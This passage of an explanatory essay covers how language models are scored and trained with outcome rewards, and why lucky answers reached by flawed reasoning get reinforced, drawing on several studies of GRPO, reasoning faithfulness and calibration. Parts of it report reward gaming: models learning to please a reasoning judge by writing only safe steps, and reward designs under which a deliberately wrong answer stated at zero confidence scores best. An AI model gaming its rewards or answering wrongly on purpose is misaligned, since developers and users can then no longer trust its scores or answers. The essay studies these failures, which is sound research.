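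The penalty makes blind guessing about primes a bad policy. On a test where half the numbers are prime and k = 4, a coin toss has an expected score of −1.5 per question. But a guess that happens to be right still earns the full point, because the penalty applies only to wrong answers. The score therefore doesn't show which right answers were lucky.

A system with no ability can also score well. With k = 4, the program that prints "composite" for every 12-digit number scores about 0.81 per question, because its 96% success rate is well above the 80% threshold.

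*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) uses a penalty of 4 to compare three commercial systems that answer questions from a collection of documents. The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, which makes one of the three. They gave each system the same 1,000 documents and asked 1,000 factual questions three times over. The documents didn't contain the answers to 18 of the questions, so a system that was supposed to rely on them should have declined to answer those.

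The system using Google's Gemini answered 53 of the 54 times it was asked one of those 18 questions, and 33 of its answers were correct. An accuracy score would count those 33 as successes, and adding only a penalty for wrong answers wouldn't change that. The researchers could tell that the documents didn't support these answers only because they knew what the documents left out, and they marked all such answers as wrong.

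The model may have learned the facts behind those 33 answers in training, so they weren't necessarily lucky. But only 62% of its unsupported answers were right, compared with 97% of all its answers, so it was using a much less dependable source for them. Supported and unsupported answers would look the same to a user who trusted the system because of its documents.

### Other ways to mark a test

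Teachers have worried about guessing for a century and invented many alternatives to counting right answers. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tested six of them on 31 language models, using multiple-choice questions from three benchmarks ranging from school science to graduate subjects.

| Scheme | What the model does | How it scores with n options |
|---|---|---|
| Negative marking | Picks an answer or abstains | 1 if right, −1/(n − 1) if wrong, 0 for abstaining |
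| Elimination | Lists the options it thinks are wrong | The share of wrong options it eliminates, or 0 if it eliminates the right one |
| Elimination with penalties | Lists the options it thinks are wrong | 1/(n − 1) for each wrong option it eliminates, −1 for eliminating the right one |
| Confidence-based marking | Picks an answer and a confidence level | Low: 1 or 0. Medium: 2 or −2. High: 3 or −6 |
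| Point allocation | Gives every option a probability | More for putting a high probability on the right option |
| Answer until correct | Tries again after each wrong answer | 1 for succeeding at the first attempt, falling in equal steps to 0 at the last |

Negative marking and confidence-based marking ranked the models in much the same order as plain accuracy. The other four schemes changed the order more than rewording the ordinary instructions did. Answering until correct was often the best predictor of which models people prefer on LLM Arena, a site where users vote between models' replies. It also required the most computation, because it takes several attempts per question.

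Negative marking produces similar rankings for models that never abstain because it lowers their scores without changing their order. If such a model gets a share a of four-option questions right, its score is a − (1 − a)/3, which rises and falls with a. *Check The Scoreboard* found that GPT models rarely abstained, while Cohere's Command-R+ often did. So the similar rankings don't show that penalties are useless. Penalties might have more effect on models trained with them in mind.

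Confidence-based marking gives more information about which correct answers were lucky, if models report their confidence honestly. Medium confidence has a higher expected score than low when the chance of being right is above two-thirds, and high confidence has the highest expected score above 80%. A model whose confidence is low should therefore choose "low", and a lucky answer then earns 1 point instead of the 3 it would earn at high confidence. But a wrong answer at low confidence loses no points, so this scheme doesn't discourage guessing.

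Asking the same question in two ways can also expose a fragile answer. A model that picks option B when asked for the right answer shouldn't eliminate B when asked for the wrong ones. If it does, the contradiction suggests that the model could easily have missed the right answer, which scoring that answer alone wouldn't show. Larger models and models that reason before answering contradicted themselves less often.

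### How training reinforces a lucky answer

During training, marks also change how a model answers. *Outcome reward* is a training signal that depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Developers use it widely for mathematics and code because a program can check the answers. One common method, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), compares several answers to the same question.

Suppose the model writes four answers. Two are right, but one of them rests on invalid reasoning. One of the two wrong answers is a good derivation with a slip in the last line. The checker scores only the final answers, so both right answers get a reward of 1 and both wrong answers get 0.

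The algorithm then works out each answer's *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the rewards are). Here the average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so a right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and a wrong one has −1.

| Reasoning | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Right | 1 | +1 |
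| Invalid | Right | 1 | +1 |
| Valid until a slip in the last line | Wrong | 0 | −1 |
| Invalid | Wrong | 0 | −1 |

Finally, the algorithm adjusts the network to make answers with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable. It applies the same advantage to every word of an answer, so it reinforces the invalid steps in the lucky solution as much as the valid steps in the sound one. It also makes the good steps before the slip in the incorrect solution less likely.

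The effect can be larger on harder questions. If the lucky answer is the only right one of the four, the average reward falls to 0.25 and the answer's advantage rises to about +1.73. "I don't know" gets a reward of 0, the same as a confident mistake.

### Does sound reasoning win in the long run?

One group of four shows what can happen to a lucky answer, but training uses many groups. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that, over many examples, training favors sound reasoning because it produces correct answers more often.

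Their main assumption, which they call *logical coherence*, is that a sound derivation is more likely to end in a right answer than an unsound one. Let α be the success rate of sound derivations and β that of unsound ones, so that α > β. If a share s of the model's derivations are sound, and the groups are large, the average advantages are

(1 − s)(α − β)/σ for sound derivations, and −s(α − β)/σ for unsound ones,

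where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The first is always positive and the second always negative.

For example, suppose half the derivations are sound, and that 90% of the sound ones and 30% of the unsound ones reach the right answer. The average reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.49. Each lucky success still has an advantage of about +0.8, but unsound derivations fail more often than they succeed, and each failure has an advantage of about −1.2. The average advantage is therefore about −0.6 for unsound derivations and +0.6 for sound ones.

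Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail. If every number in the training questions were prime, as in the 2023 test of GPT-4, a habit of answering "prime" would always give the right answer. A model that actually divided the numbers might be wrong one time in ten, and training would then favour the habit. Even where unsound reasoning does badly on average, a particular shortcut may do well. In the example above, a shortcut that was right 80% of the time would beat the average of 60%, and training would reinforce it.

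Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version that other researchers had trained by outcome reward. The usual measure, *Pass@K*, is the chance that at least one of K attempts has the right answer. On this measure, the original model caught up with the trained one as K grew, and sometimes overtook it. Some researchers had concluded that such training only makes a model quicker to find solutions it could already reach.

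Wen and colleagues instead counted an attempt only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct, a measure they call *CoT-Pass@K*. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead on problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), even with 1,024 attempts. The 2025 problems are better evidence because they came out after the original model's training data ended. Training made little difference on two easier sets of problems and none on a set with many physics questions.

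These results rely on a small AI model to judge the reasoning. Wen and colleagues had it judge each solution several times and checked some of the hardest cases by hand, but in later experiments, other AI judges accepted many solutions with spoiled reasoning if the final answer was right. Wen and colleagues also repeated the training. The share of right answers with sound reasoning began to rise almost at once, but after 180 steps, when the model being trained got nearly all the easier training questions right, a substantial share of its solutions still contained flaws.

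### When the reasoning does no work

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. They measured two things in Qwen2.5-3B before and after training it with outcome rewards on 40 kinds of puzzle.

*Causal importance* measures how much the reasoning changes the answer. The researchers cut the reasoning off at successive points, made the model answer immediately, and compared the probability of its final answer at each point with the probability after the full reasoning. If the probability hardly changes, the model had in effect settled on its answer before it started writing.

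*Sufficiency* measures whether the reasoning points to an answer by itself. The researchers removed the answer from the text and gave the rest to a second model, once with the question and once without. The reasoning counts as sufficient if the second model gives the same answer both times.

Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and sufficiency fell on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On one task, the model had to transform a grid of numbers in several steps. Its accuracy improved, but its reasoning shrank to a vague plan that never showed the grid changing.

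Yu and colleagues also trained models to answer without reasoning. On the tasks where both measures had ended up low, these models did about 5 percentage points better on average than the models that reasoned. On the other tasks, they did 18 points worse.

This doesn't contradict Wen and colleagues' theorem, because neither measure tests whether reasoning is valid. Someone who reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes depends entirely on that step, and a reader can follow it to the same answer, but the method is wrong. A model may also write out a valid derivation that has no effect on its answer, because it could already produce that answer without it. The two studies also used models of very different sizes and different kinds of problem. But Yu and colleagues' results do make a sound written derivation weaker evidence that the model reached its answer by a sound method.

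### Lucky answers that help at first

In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied *flawed positives*, which are right answers with at least one invalid step. In three models, before any further training, an AI judge found such flaws in 20% to 40% of the right answers. When the researchers then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by outcome reward, its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its right answers that were flawed stayed at about 30%.

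The theorem predicts more sound reasoning overall, which is compatible with a constant share of right answers having flawed reasoning. If accuracy rises from 20% to 60% while that share stays at 30%, right answers with sound reasoning rise from 14% of all attempts to 42%. But those with flawed reasoning also triple, from 6% to 18%. The share of right answers with sound reasoning rose in Wen and colleagues' training run but not in Ding and colleagues'. The models and judges were different, so it isn't clear why the results differ.

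Ding and colleagues also tried treating every correct answer reached by flawed reasoning as a failure. The model improved more slowly at first but ended up performing better on the 2024 AIME problems. Their explanation is that rewarding shortcuts helps a model that can't yet solve a problem properly, but leads it to keep using them once it can.

They therefore designed a reward whose effect changes as the model improves. A sound success scores 1, a flawed success 0 and a failure −1. In a group of one sound success, one flawed success and two failures, the average is −0.25, so the flawed success still has an advantage of about +0.3, compared with +1.5 for the sound one. If one of the failures becomes a sound success, the average rises to +0.25 and the flawed success's advantage falls to about −0.3. The algorithm starts to discourage flawed successes when sound successes outnumber failures.

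Qwen2.5-32B trained with this reward scored 42.4% on the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 38.9% with ordinary outcome reward, and 33.5% on the 2025 problems, compared with 29.5%. Each exam has only 30 questions, so these gains amount to roughly one more right answer per exam. The AI judge found flaws in 7.1% of the right answers on the 2024 problems, down from 15.5%. When people checked 20 right answers from each model, they found flaws in two, down from four. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, where guessing is much easier, they still found flaws in seven of 20, down from ten.

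### Rewarding the steps

A more direct remedy is to reward good reasoning as well as right answers, but training then depends on the person or model that judges the reasoning. Ding and colleagues tested existing judges before training their own. One small model caught 98% of the flawed solutions in their test, but about 31% of the solutions it called flawed were sound. It tended to object to minor issues such as unsimplified fractions. Training with a judge like that would discourage a lot of valid reasoning.

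A model can also learn to score well with the judge without reasoning better. Ding and colleagues tried a reward based on the proportion of steps that came before the first error. The model learned to write down only the steps it was very confident about, so the reward encouraged the jumps in reasoning it was meant to prevent. The model's results improved early on and then stalled.

When Mang and colleagues used marking schemes in training, unsound reasoning fell by much less in the human grading than in the AI grading. This points to the same difficulty. Rewarding reasoning reduces the flaws that the judge can detect, but reasoning with flaws the judge misses still earns full marks.

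Yu and colleagues had more success with two other approaches. In the first, they showed the model a few worked solutions from a stronger model before outcome training. On eight tasks where the reasoning had become nearly useless, 64 examples raised sufficiency from under 0.1 to about 0.65. In the second, they added causal importance or sufficiency to the reward, which improved the reasoning without lowering accuracy.

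Since sufficiency compares a second model's answers with and without the question, a model could raise its score by copying the question into its reasoning. Yu and colleagues tested for this by removing paraphrases of the question, and most of the improvement didn't appear to come from copying. But rewarding sufficient reasoning can still reward invalid reasoning, because an invalid argument can point to an answer as clearly as a valid one.

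### Rewarding honest confidence

Another remedy is to leave the reasoning alone and have the model state how likely its answer is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, give a model 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtract the squared difference between its stated confidence and that score.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
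|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | −1 |
| 95% | 0.9975 | −0.9025 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

A lucky guess given with an honest confidence of 50% now earns less than a right answer that the model had good reason to be sure of. A lucky guess given with 100% confidence still earns a full point, but overstating confidence in guesses lowers the average score over many questions. If a guess has an even chance of being right, claiming 100% confidence earns 0 on average, while reporting 50% earns 0.25.

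More generally, if an answer has probability p of being right, stating a confidence of p gives the highest average reward, which is p². So the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating that probability as its confidence.

In experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, this brought the model's stated confidence much closer to its actual accuracy on the kinds of question it had trained on. On questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 3 percentage points, compared with 37 under ordinary outcome reward. In mathematics, the gap was 10 points instead of 26. Accuracy hardly changed in either case.

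The choice of penalty can determine whether a model benefits from giving a wrong answer on purpose. Forecasters often use the *log loss*, which also rewards honest probabilities but grows without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero. If a developer replaces the squared gap with the log loss, an answer with a 50% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 50% scores an average of 0.5 for correctness minus a penalty of 0.69, or −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% scores 0. A model that is less than about 65% sure of its best answer would therefore score better by giving one it knows is wrong.

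Removing the point for correctness causes the same problem even with the squared penalty, because a model that deliberately answers wrongly and reports zero confidence is perfectly calibrated. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that models trained only on log loss or only on squared error lost almost all their accuracy. One small model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

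Even Damani and colleagues' reward works much less well on unfamiliar material. When the model trained on the paragraph questions was tested on six other sets of questions, the average gap was still 21 points, compared with 46 under ordinary outcome reward. The model could also give high confidence to two answers that couldn't both be right.

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extended the method so that a model lists several answers with a confidence for each. For a patient with a fever and pain in the lower right abdomen, it might suggest both appendicitis and a kidney stone. On a set of medical cases, the lists contained more correct diagnoses than separate attempts by a model trained to give one answer. But the first diagnosis on each list was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model.

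Honest confidence also doesn't show how the model reached its answer. A program that prints "composite, 96% confident" for every 12-digit number would earn an average reward of about 0.93 on random numbers, while a flawless primality test would earn 1. The reward therefore favors learning the test, but only slightly if few of the training questions use primes.

### What a lucky answer does to the next one

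Training gives developers a practical reason to care how a model reached a correct answer. If they reward a model for simplifying a fraction correctly by crossing out matching digits, they make it more likely to use that method again, including on fractions like 12/24, where it gives 1/4 instead of 1/2.

In their conditional-probability reply, Goldman and Olsson argue that a correct answer from a reliable source comes with a better chance of later correct answers. In their example, the navigation system would be just as reliable at the second fork if the driver had never asked at the first. Training creates a stronger link, because the answer itself helps cause the later successes or failures. The swamping argument doesn't defeat this reason for caring how an answer was produced, because the later answers are goods that don't exist yet.

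But the reason applies only to answers that developers use for training. If a user's question about a 12-digit number never becomes training data, a lucky "prime" has no effect on what the model does next. The reason also doesn't depend on the answer being correct. The derivation with a slip in its last line was wrong, but a developer would still have good reason to encourage most of its steps.

Ding and colleagues' results make it even harder to judge an answer's value by its effect on training. Early on, a lucky success can be worth rewarding because it helps the model towards problems it can't yet solve properly. If usefulness in training determined an answer's value, the same lucky answer would be valuable in the first week and harmful a month later, even though only the model had changed, not the answer's correctness or the luck behind it. So the effects of training explain why developers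 should care about the model's method, but they don't show that this one correct answer would have been worth more if the model had reached it soundly.
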